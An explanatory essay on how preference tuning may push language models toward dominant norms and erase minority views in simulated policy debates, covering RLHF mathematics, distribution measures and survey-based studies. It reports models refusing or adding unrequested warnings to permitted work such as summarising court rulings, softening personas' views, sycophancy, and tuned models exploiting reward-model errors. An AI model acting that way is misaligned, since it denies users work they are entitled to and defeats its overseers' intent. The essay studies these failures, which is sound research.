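# Over-alignment of language models to dominant norms and the loss of minority values in simulated policy debates

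## How language models are tuned and how they simulate policy debates

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Before releasing a model, a company usually trains it further to give answers that human raters and the company approve of. Researchers have begun to use the resulting models as stand-ins for citizens in simulated policy debates. For example, they instruct one copy of a model to speak as a retired farmer and another as a city nurse, have the copies debate a policy, and read the discussion for signs of what a real public might say.

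Training a model for approval may push it toward dominant norms, meaning the values and views favoured by those who supply or control the training signal. A model is over-aligned when it conforms to these norms more than the task calls for, so that it can no longer faithfully express views that people really hold. The values most at risk are those held by a smaller part of the population, whether or not those people form a demographic minority. Over-alignment could remove these values from a simulated debate, or distort them so much that the people who hold them would not recognise them.

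### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a model solely to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can only continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the privileges of farmers under a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned descendant of the same base model, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped. A base model also has no fixed speaker, so it continues in whatever voice the text calls for, whether the text is a sermon or a forum quarrel.

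Alignment tuning is the training that turns this text-predicting model into an assistant. The standard recipe dates from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team started from GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, and hired about 40 contractors to supply human judgments for the training.

The contractors first wrote example answers to prompts. In this stage, called instruction tuning, the model was still trained to predict the next word, but on requests followed by good responses. The stage used about 13,000 prompts. After instruction tuning, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", whereas a base model might continue with similar questions about other countries. Instruction tuning also sets the format of a conversation, with special markers separating the user's turns, the assistant's turns, and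 an opening "system" message in which whoever runs the model can set its role. Descriptions of simulated citizens usually go in the system message.

The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worse for each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number.

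In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because a reward model only approximates what people want, training a language model to maximize the score without limit eventually produces answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Developers therefore commonly subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the tuned model drifts from its starting point. The balance between score and penalty determines how much of the original range of answers survives. The method did well on its developers' chosen measure, with evaluators preferring the tuned model's output to that of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

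Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, omits the separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert points out that this method still fits a reward model implicitly, inside the language model, and has the same objective as the method that trains one separately.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the team had picked them partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. Even so, they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To save money, the team had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each,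 so any disagreement about those comparisons went unrecorded. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions and settled the doubtful cases.

Many developers now use a strong language model instead of a human rater to choose the better response in each pair. Some companies also publish documents that set out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses its constitution as a guide in training. According to Lambert, by 2026 developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and several laboratories train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one. Preference training is now one of several stages, but it is still the one that shapes tone and responses on matters with no checkable answer, which include most questions of policy and value. The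 raters, models and companies that guide this training are not a representative sample of the public, so a dominant norm in the model may not be the majority view in any country.

### Personas and silicon sampling

A persona is a description in the prompt of the person the model has to speak as. It can be as short as an age, a sex and a region, or as long as a paragraph of biography.

The use of personas as survey respondents goes back to *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022, published in *Political Analysis* in 2023). The paper drew on thousands of real participants in American surveys, chiefly the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. For each participant, the researchers wrote a short first-person backstory from recorded facts such as race, age, party and income. They gave the backstory to GPT-3 and counted the model's continuation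 as the answer of one "silicon subject". In one of their studies, the continuation was a list of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, and human judges thought a person had written the model's lists about as often as they thought so of lists people had actually written.

The method rests on an argument by Argyle and colleagues that GPT-3 has many biases, each tied to a kind of speaker, and that the right backstory selects among them. Critics usually treat a model's bias as a single lean. Argyle and colleagues called the degree to which these many biases match the patterns in real groups "algorithmic fidelity".

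They gave the name silicon sampling to the procedure for turning such answers into an estimate for a whole population. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate, so a model's unprompted answers over-represent some kinds of people. The remedy is to take the mix of backstories from a proper survey and only the answers from the model. With V for a vote or opinion and B for a backstory, the estimate is

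P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B),

where the sum runs over all backstories, the model supplies P(V | B), and the survey supplies P(B). Suppose, to take invented figures, that a town consists of 70% homeowners and 30% renters, and that 40% of the homeowner personas and 70% of the renter personas support a zoning change. The estimate for the town is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 49%. The formula corrects who is in the sample. It cannot correct what the model makes each of them say: if real renters support the change at 90%, weighting the renter personas properly will not reveal it. Later researchers have been much more doubtful than the founding paper about how accurate P(V | B) is.

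The original work used GPT-3 as a base model, the same one that Ouyang and colleagues set out to tune. Most models that people use for simulation today have gone through alignment tuning, so the early evidence does not necessarily apply to them. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, by Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, including Argyle (2025), addresses this problem by comparing aligned and unaligned versions of six open-source models as simulators of human attitudes.

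### How a simulated policy debate runs

Unlike silicon sampling, which collects answers from each persona separately, a simulated policy debate has the personas respond to one another. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most fully documented examples, on Korean policy questions, with six language models current in autumn 2026. They followed a protocol that Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues used in 2024 for debates between simulated partisans.

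They first drew a pool of 640 personas, all fictional South Koreans, from a public collection built on census data. The pool had four personas for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona's profile went into the system message and gave facts such as occupation and household, followed by a short life story.

To give each persona a starting position, the team asked all 640 eight policy questions in private, each with two possible answers. One question was whether to solve environmental problems through stronger penalties and law enforcement or through the voluntary efforts of citizens and firms. Because language models are sensitive to the labels and order of answers, the team left out labels such as A and B and randomized the order. There was no neutral option. The researchers then placed the personas in rooms of six, normally with three on each side. In some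 runs they instead assigned positions at random, with odds based on the views of the persona's demographic groups in real national surveys. They also varied whether an agent began the debate with no reminder of its side, one line stating which side it supported, or an opening speech defending that side.

The six agents in a room are the same language model, called six times with six different profiles, so any tendency of the model is present in all six.

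Each debate lasted three rounds and consisted of eighteen short speeches. The agents spoke in random order in each round. On its turn, an agent received the issue, the two positions and the full transcript so far, with instructions to continue the discussion and state its view in two to four sentences. Its reply was then added to the transcript for the next speaker.

The researchers measured stances separately from the debate. Before the debate and after every round, they privately asked each agent the original two-way question, along with the transcript of any debate so far. They never added the answers to the conversation. A researcher can therefore notice when an agent argues for one side in the debate but chooses the other in private, or changes sides without announcing it.

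The last step is to produce a result. Jang and colleagues counted how many of the six agents ended on each side and averaged the count over many rooms. Other designs produce a text instead. In *Plurals*, a software toolkit by Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2025), the user decides which agents see which others' contributions, and a moderator, itself a language model, can summarize the exchange. The toolkit can draw its personas from the American National Election Studies, so a user who wants a man from California gets the demographics and political stances of a real respondent who fits that description.

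People propose such simulations mostly to save money. Real deliberation, in which citizens receive balanced information and spend days arguing over it, is expensive and therefore rare. Before testing a simulated version, Jang and colleagues explain that it might show policymakers in advance which arguments come up, which groups might side together, where disagreement persists, and how opinions shift once people have heard the other side. Ashkinaze and colleagues imagine a chief executive who tries out a work-from-home policy on simulated employees, giving extra weight to those it affects most, and a housing group looking for the best way to present a plan for a homeless shelter. They say that human deliberation inspired their system but that the system is not meant to replace it. Argyle and colleagues proposed a more modest use, in which social scientists explore hypotheses on simulated subjects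 before paying for human ones.

All of these uses depend on the simulation including people who object. For example, an executive who wants to know which parts of a memo employees will object to learns little if the simulated employees all find it reasonable.

### The argument in four premises

The suspicion that they will not turn up can be set out as four premises.

1. Alignment tuning favours dominant norms. Tuning makes approved answers more probable, so views that the raters or the developer disfavour should be rarer in a tuned model than in the base model it came from. A comparison of the two can test this.

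2. The effect survives when the user tells the model to play someone else. A chatbot's default opinions would do little harm to a simulation if a good persona were enough to bring the missing views back. The premise holds that it is not enough, and that the persona of a dissenter still speaks, to some degree, with the assistant's values.

3. Debate among the agents adds to the effect. Some dissent may be present at the start and fade as the rounds go by, because agents with minority positions abandon or soften them. The loss at the end is then larger than a survey of the same personas would have revealed.

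4. The policy result is therefore distorted. The final vote or summary differs from the one that the same debate would have produced with minority values intact. This needs more than the truth of the other three premises, since the loss must also be large enough to reach the result, and that depends on what the result is. If five agents favour a policy and the one opponent gives way, the majority stays where it was. A vote count would hardly register the change, while a list of objections would lose the only one it had.

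## What over-alignment to dominant norms means

Whether a model conforms too much to dominant norms depends on its task. A model that helps a child with homework can reasonably leave out the case for abolishing compulsory schooling. But if a user tells the same model to speak as a parent who wants compulsory schooling abolished, and the model omits that case or argues it weakly, the model is over-aligned.

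Other writers use "over-alignment" for different faults. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, apply it to overly cautious answers to health questions, which they argue can harm people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also mention an earlier, informal use for models that defer too readily to the user, which is usually called sycophancy. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, use it for the refusals and unrequested warnings that Swiss court staff get when they ask a model to translate or summarize rulings on violent crime. In all these uses, a model shows too much of a trait that its developers wanted. In over-alignment to dominant norms, that trait is agreement with prevailing values.

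An over-aligned model may still be able to describe views that it fails to express in a simulation. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found that models could describe the spread of opinion in a group more accurately than they could simulate it. Models can also leave unstated the positions they would take if forced to choose. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) compares two models, Muse and Sonnet, which both avoid a verdict in about 88% of their replies on policy. When forced to choose on the same questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% of them and Sonnet on 4%. If nobody in a simulated debate voices a view, the transcript therefore does not show whether the model could have produced it. If it could, a better prompt might bring the view out.

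### Four failures

At least four failures go by the name of over-alignment, and a model can have one without the others.

A model has a shifted centre when its typical answer differs from the population's. If most people in a town want a bypass but most of the model's simulated residents oppose it, the centre has shifted, even if the simulation includes both views.

A model has a narrowed spread when its simulated answers lose the disagreement found among real people. If 60% of a town's residents want a bypass and every simulated resident wants it, the model gets the most common answer right but leaves out the residents who oppose it.

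Two measures help to separate these failures. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|,

where P(i) and Q(i) are the shares that choose option i. It equals the fraction of answers one would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they have no option in common.

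Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(P) = −Σ P(i) log₂ P(i),

where an option that nobody chooses adds nothing. Entropy is 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer and reaches its maximum when all options are equally popular. For three options the maximum is about 1.58 bits. Researchers often divide by the maximum, which gives a normalized entropy between 0 and 1.

Suppose that the public splits 55/30/15 over three options, and that two models, X and Y, try to reproduce the split.

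| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Distance from the public | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0 | 1.41 bits |
| Model X | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.29 bits |
| Model Y | 15% | 30% | 55% | 0.40 | 1.41 bits |

The distance is ½ (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.40 for X and ½ (0.40 + 0 + 0.40) = 0.40 for Y, but the two models would produce very different debates. A meeting of twenty people that mirrored the public would have eleven supporters of option 1, six of option 2 and three of option 3. X would produce nineteen supporters of option 1, one of option 2 and none of option 3. Option 1 would still win a vote, as it would among the public, but nobody would speak for option 3. Y would produce three, six and eleven supporters, so every option would have a speaker, but option 3 would win instead of option 1. The distance does not distinguish X's narrowed spread from Y's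 shifted centre, but the entropy does.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports total variation distances of about 0.06 when two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, estimated how groups of Europeans had answered opinion surveys. A distance of 0.40 is large by comparison, although estimating a group's answers is a different task from speaking for its members.

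Total variation distance also ignores the order of the options. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* If everyone in a survey answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would be the same distance from them as one that always answered "not at all". They used the Wasserstein distance instead, which counts how many steps along the scale each share has to move. If the three options in our example are, in order, raising a tax, keeping it and cutting it, X is 0.55 steps from the public and Y is 0.80.

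Neither distance nor entropy, taken over a whole population, reveals flattened groups, in which the members of a group all answer alike. Suppose that a town has equal numbers of young and old residents, and that each age group splits evenly over the bypass. A model that makes every young resident a supporter and every old resident an opponent gets the town's total exactly right. Its distance is 0 and its entropy is the correct 1 bit. The error appears only when one splits the entropy into two parts:

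H(V) = H(V | G) + I(V; G),

where V is the view and G is the group. H(V | G) is the average disagreement inside the groups, and I(V; G) is the part of the variety that group membership accounts for. In the real town all of the variety lies inside the groups. In the simulated town all of it lies between them, and the young opponent and the old supporter no longer exist. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, distinguish flattening from misportrayal, in which a model describes a group as outsiders see it. The effect can be large: in the Korean data of Jang and colleagues, two people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same two environmental measures from a list of nine 3.7% of the time, and personas run on the model GPT-6-sol did so 46.3% of the time.

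Refusal and softening are both failures to express a view. A model refuses when it declines to voice the view, and softens when it adds so many concessions that the view's opponents could accept it. Researchers need to count the two separately. When Wuhrmann and colleagues gave five models passages from Swiss criminal rulings, GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of the requests for a summary and never added a warning. Gemma 4 31B almost never refused, so a count of refusals alone would have missed the warnings it attached to 26.5% of its translations.

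Softening is harder to score than refusal because some people do hold moderate or uncertain views. *Clash of Languages* (2026) rates hedging on a five-point scale, from a direct argument with no caveats to a text whose position is barely discernible. A high score is a fault only if the real speaker would have been blunter. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which tests models in role-played political scenarios, found that most models argued both sides while reasoning and then settled on a compromise. That suits a simulated mediator, but it misrepresents a participant who firmly opposes a proposal.

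### Factual correction and safety limits

Users often want uniform answers. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that the value of variety in a model's output depends on the aim. Answers should converge when the aim is factual accuracy or safety, but when the aim is to represent people, convergence leaves some of them out.

This separates each of the four failures from correct behaviour. If a question has a right answer, a model that always gives it has not shifted the centre or narrowed the spread, even if half the public gets the answer wrong. A model has not flattened a group by having all its members give the same answer about when the polls close, or by having them agree where they really do agree, which a survey can check. A model softens a persona's moral conviction when it adds "others may reasonably disagree", but adding "the evidence does not support this" to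 a false claim is a correction.

Many policy questions involve both facts and values. Evidence can show whether a congestion charge reduces traffic, but whether the charge is fair to drivers who cannot afford it depends on values. A model that treats the traffic data as proof of its own answer to the fairness question goes beyond correcting factual errors.

A justified safety limit depends on the harm a text could do, for example by giving someone a recipe for a weapon, and applies whoever is speaking, whereas over-alignment depends on how unwelcome a view is. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes sample instructions for a model asked to argue for a position. The model should give the best case the position's defenders would give, and should decline on grounds of harm only for very extreme positions, such as those that advocate endangering children or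 targeted political violence. One can check a particular refusal by reversing the politics of the request and keeping the danger the same. If the model then complies, the original refusal was not enforcing a safety limit.

### Whose norms are dominant

A norm can be dominant in at least four senses. It may be the view of most of the public, the view of most of the raters whose judgments train the model, the developer's policy, or the most common view in online text. LaCroix (2026) argues more generally in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that developers, users and the people a system affects often want different things, so one has to ask for whom the system is aligned.

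Which values count as the majority's depends on which public is meant, and a public may have no majority. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, into five types by their values. The largest type made up 37.1% of respondents, so a model that matched it perfectly would still differ in values from most people in the survey.

The other three senses can differ within a single model. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studied a model from Anthropic whose original training text was mostly English. Its raters were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census, but the company's written principles encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used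 a different mix of raters, many of them from Southeast Asia, so even "what raters prefer" differs between companies.

The failure to expect also depends on which sense of "dominant" is meant. Raters who lean one way may shift the centre of the debate in that direction. A developer's policy of neutrality may instead soften positions on every side, including those that most of the public holds. Online text has a separate effect. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) distinguishes drift toward the average of the training text from the narrowing that later tuning adds.

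### Three test cases

The definition should work sensibly in awkward cases, such as a view that most of a country holds but most raters probably reject. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 83.08% of Russians and 41.2% of Americans had chosen it in surveys.

Nobody had asked the model to represent Russians, so its distance from Russian opinion does not by itself make it over-aligned. It would be over-aligned if it answered the same way in a simulated debate among Russians, and the lost view would be that of the national majority. The model also did not simply copy its raters' opinions. If the raters resembled other Americans, about two in five would have chosen the economy, but the model almost never did.

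The researchers also tried naming the country in the prompt, with a different question, about sex between unmarried adults. By default, the model called it morally unacceptable 0.8% of the time. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model overshot the real population's disapproval and gave a stereotyped view of the group. It chose "morally unacceptable" 73.9% of the time, although only about 31% of Russians had done so, and "morally acceptable" 0.5% of the time, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen that answer.

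A model that cannot give a minority's own reasons is over-aligned to dominant norms, even when it takes the minority's position. Suppose a small religious community wants to keep lessons on gender identity out of primary schools. All the models in *PoliticsBench* disapproved of teaching gender theory to elementary school students, so a comparison of positions might show nothing missing. But a minority's values are connected, and these parents may object because they believe God has given families authority over a child's upbringing. A persona that argues only that the pupils are too young reaches the same conclusion but leaves out their reasons. The difference would show on a related issue, such as whether older pupils may skip the same lessons.

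The last case is a false factual belief. Suppose a few residents think a planned phone mast will give their children cancer. An assistant that tells them the evidence does not support this is correcting an error, however many people hold the belief. In a simulated planning meeting, a persona representing these residents should still voice the belief, because real residents would and the planners need to be ready for it. A summary of the meeting can then report that residents hold the belief and that it is false.

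Models have confused these two tasks. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) reports that GPT-4o correctly confirmed that a speaker held a stated belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but 64.4% of the time when it was false. GPT-4o is an old model, but the tests show how a model in the habit of correcting false claims can also deny that someone believes them. The residents may also want the company to consult them before it builds near their homes, which is a value that evidence about cancer can't refute.

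### What models say without a persona

The first large measurements came in 2023. For the United States, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center polls. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded the probability each model gave each answer, and compared these probabilities with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups. Their similarity score, based on the Wasserstein distance, is 1 for a perfect match. All 60 groups matched the overall public more closely than any of the models did.

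The base models came closest to moderate, lower-income Americans, while OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income ones. The base model davinci had a similarity score of 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives, compared with 0.721 and 0.683 for the tuned model text-davinci-003. The tuned model therefore leaned toward liberals but resembled them less than the base model did, apparently because its answers were less varied. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which exaggerates the agreement among Democrats.

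Durmus and colleagues extended the approach across countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. By default, their model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. To their surprise, the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions its answers resembled.

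Later work made these results harder to interpret. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and found that the order and labels of the options strongly influenced the answers. Many models favoured whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders, the answers were split almost evenly among the options. A model that answers almost at random will seem to best represent whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever that group believes. The bias towards A can also look like a narrower range of opinion, because a model that always picks A seems certain until someone reorders the options.

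Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with reordered options and reported that their results held, so the criticism does not invalidate their findings. It does weaken claims, based on slightly higher scores, that a model "represents" a group, especially for small models and base models. Option order still affects small models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the options moved the average answer of a 3.5-billion-parameter model by about a fifth of the scale.

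More recent surveys avoid some of these faults and find a similar social pattern. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each. They let the models answer freely and compared each model's most common answer with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated or less religious. Among social groups, Muslims fell furthest below the average, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was larger, about 0.09. These differences are modest, and not all fit the picture of a metropolitan elite, since people living on farms or in the countryside scored above average.

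The scores in this study also show that a model can appear to represent people's views when it is only moderating its answers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall agreement (0.745), but it tended to choose the midpoint of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. It also refused 20.8% of the time, and the researchers dropped eight questions, several of them controversial, because not every model answered them.

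*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) found that the default answers of four models were between 0.31 and 0.37 from the human distributions on 101 World Values Survey questions. Part of that distance is unavoidable, because the study compared one answer per question with the answers of a whole population. If the public splits 55/30/15 across three answers, even the most common answer has a total variation distance of 0.45 from the public's distribution.

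Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* by collecting as many judgments from a model as they had from people. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, with 51,776 judgments by other users. One poster had declined to pay for a brother's graduate school. The researchers had a model rewrite each post in neutral terms to make the tested models less likely to recognize it or side with its author. Ten models then judged the dilemmas, and the researchers measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that found the behaviour acceptable. Because there were only two possible verdicts, this gap equals the total variation distance.

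The average gap between how often the models gave a verdict and how often people did was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. The models matched people well where at least 90% of people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the gap for the GPT models rose to about 0.34. At an exact 50/50 split, a gap of that size would mean giving one verdict 84% of the time.

Some of this rise follows from arithmetic. A model that always gave the majority verdict would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. The results therefore show that the models' answers vary less than human opinion does, which easy questions cannot reveal, but not that the models understand contested dilemmas less well than easy ones.

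The researchers also sorted the values that people and models cited in their reasoning into 60 kinds, such as autonomy, honesty and care. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' citations and only 35.2% of the people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' citations and 5.5% of the people's. Normalized entropy, which is higher when citations are spread more evenly across values, averaged 0.46 per dilemma for models and 0.57 for people, and the difference was greatest where people disagreed most. The people all used one English-language forum, probably with mostly Western norms, so a broader public might cite a still wider range of values.

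*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgments of 11 models with those of 100 human annotators on everyday rules of conduct. The models agreed more closely with younger and higher-income people. The estimate is rough because there were so few annotators, but the American and European surveys show the same income pattern.

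## How preference training can turn a majority view into nearly the only view

Tuned models often give the same answer almost every time to questions on which people disagree. Unrepresentative raters could cause this, but it could also happen when raters disagree in the same proportions as the public. A preference that 60% of raters share can become an answer that the model gives 98% of the time.

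### From comparisons to rewards

Suppose that raters compare two equally well-written answers about rent control. Answer A supports it, answer B opposes it, and 60% of the raters prefer A. To turn these comparisons into a score, or reward, for each answer, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, the probability that a rater prefers A is

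P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. If the gap is zero, the formula predicts an even split.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. The best fit here makes the formula equal 0.6, so the ratio of e^r(A) to e^r(B) is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The gap r(A) − r(B) is therefore ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

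The usual reading of the formula is that each answer has one true quality, which raters perceive imperfectly. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to model training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) object that this reading treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise. The 40% who chose B may be landlords who would choose it every time. The reward model receives the question and the answers but not the rater's identity, so it learns the same gap of 0.405 whether the raters were unsure or firmly divided.

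### From rewards to probabilities

If training only maximized the average reward, the best strategy would be to give answer A every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this would be true even if only 51% of raters preferred A.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model works against this. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

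KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The starting model gives answer y probability π₀(y), and the tuned model gives it probability π(y). Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the divergence of π from π₀, where the developer chooses β. A large β keeps the tuned model close to the starting model.

With only two answers, one can find the best balance with a little calculus. Let q be the starting probability of A and p the new one. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

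ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(q / (1 − q)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β.

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of A. Training therefore multiplies the starting odds by e^(gap/β), which in this example is 1.5^(1/β). The same rule for any number of answers is

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

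The table shows how often the tuned model gives answer A when 60% of raters prefer it.

| Starting share of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |

β matters so much because it determines whether the reward gained by always answering A exceeds the KL penalty. Starting from an even split, this change raises the average reward by half the gap, about 0.20, and produces a KL divergence of ln 2, about 0.69. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.69, far more than the gain. With β = 0.1, it is only 0.07, so the best policy is to answer A almost every time.

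The table also shows that β = 1 reproduces the raters' 60/40 split only if the starting model is evenly split. If the model already splits 60/40 because it learned from text written by a public with the same split, tuning with β = 1 moves it to 69/31. This happens because the majority view is counted twice, once in the text and once among the raters.

### Assumptions and exceptions

The example assumes that the reward model fits the comparisons exactly and that training reaches the best possible balance. In practice, developers often stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues accept that this reduces the distortion but note that the model is still moving towards a distorted target.

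The values of β in the table are also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Knowing a commercial model's β therefore isn't enough to tell how far preference training has moved the model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that any answer with some probability in the starting model keeps some in the best solution, so the minority answer never disappears completely. This guarantee is of little use in a small debate. If a model gives B, the minority answer, 1.7% of the time, six independent answers will all be A about 90% of the time. With a 60/40 split, that would happen less than 5% of the time.

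A low β does not always favour the majority view. If raters reward good statements of either position equally, the reward gap is zero and the starting odds stay the same at any β. Raters might do this if they judged only clarity, or if the prompt asked for the best case for a named side.

This exception matters for simulated debates because the formula applies separately to each prompt. The prompt "What do you think of rent control?" may have a large reward gap in favour of A, while "Speak as a landlord who opposes rent control" may have a gap in favour of B. The formula therefore explains how a model's default opinions could narrow, but it does not establish that a persona's opinions narrow too. That depends on whether the reward model has learned to reward faithful role-play or still rewards A more highly.

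### Mass-covering and mode-seeking training

Next-word training doesn't have the same tendency to concentrate on one answer. If 60% of the texts about rent control support it and 40% oppose it, a model that gives support a probability of q has an average loss of

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when q is 0.6. At q = 0.98 it rises to 1.58, because the model gives a very low probability to four texts in ten. Researchers call this kind of training mass-covering because it penalizes a model for giving a low probability to anything common in the data.

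Preference training with a KL penalty works in the opposite direction. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows mathematically that it is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the tuned model to the reward-weighted distribution given above. This "reverse" divergence penalizes a model for producing answers that are rare in the target but hardly penalizes it for leaving out common ones. Researchers call it mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in a distribution.

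The difference between mass-covering and mode-seeking training is easiest to see when a model is too simple for its target. For example, opinions on a scale from 0 to 10 might cluster around 2 and 8, while the model can produce only a single bell curve. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) works through a case of this kind. Mass-covering training produces a wide curve centred at 5, where hardly anyone's opinion falls, while mode-seeking training produces a narrow curve over one cluster and misses the other.

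Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, use this contrast to explain why tuned models lose variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. A language model is flexible enough to represent two camps, but in the rent-control example with β = 0.1, the target itself gives B a probability of only 1.7%, so even a model that matched it perfectly would rarely give B.

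They argue that this happens because training turns modest differences in reward into exponential differences in probability. If β is 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, even a 51% majority among raters leaves the model with effectively one answer. They also find that reversing the direction of the penalty doesn't reliably preserve variety, because it also changes the target.

For simulated debates, this argument is more convincing than the bell-curve picture. It implies that a developer who wants to keep minority answers has to change the rewards, the starting model or the weight of the penalty, because a better training algorithm would only reach the same narrow target more precisely.

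Mode-seeking training may protect some of a model's earlier knowledge. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning preserves such knowledge better than supervised tuning because it can shift a model's most likely answers without disturbing the rest. That would fit the finding that models can describe opinions they seldom express.

### Preference collapse with a perfect reward model

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "preference collapse" for cases in which a tuned model gives almost no weight to a minority preference. They showed that the problem remains even if the reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly, because the starting model also affects the result. Other researchers had blamed inaccurate reward models.

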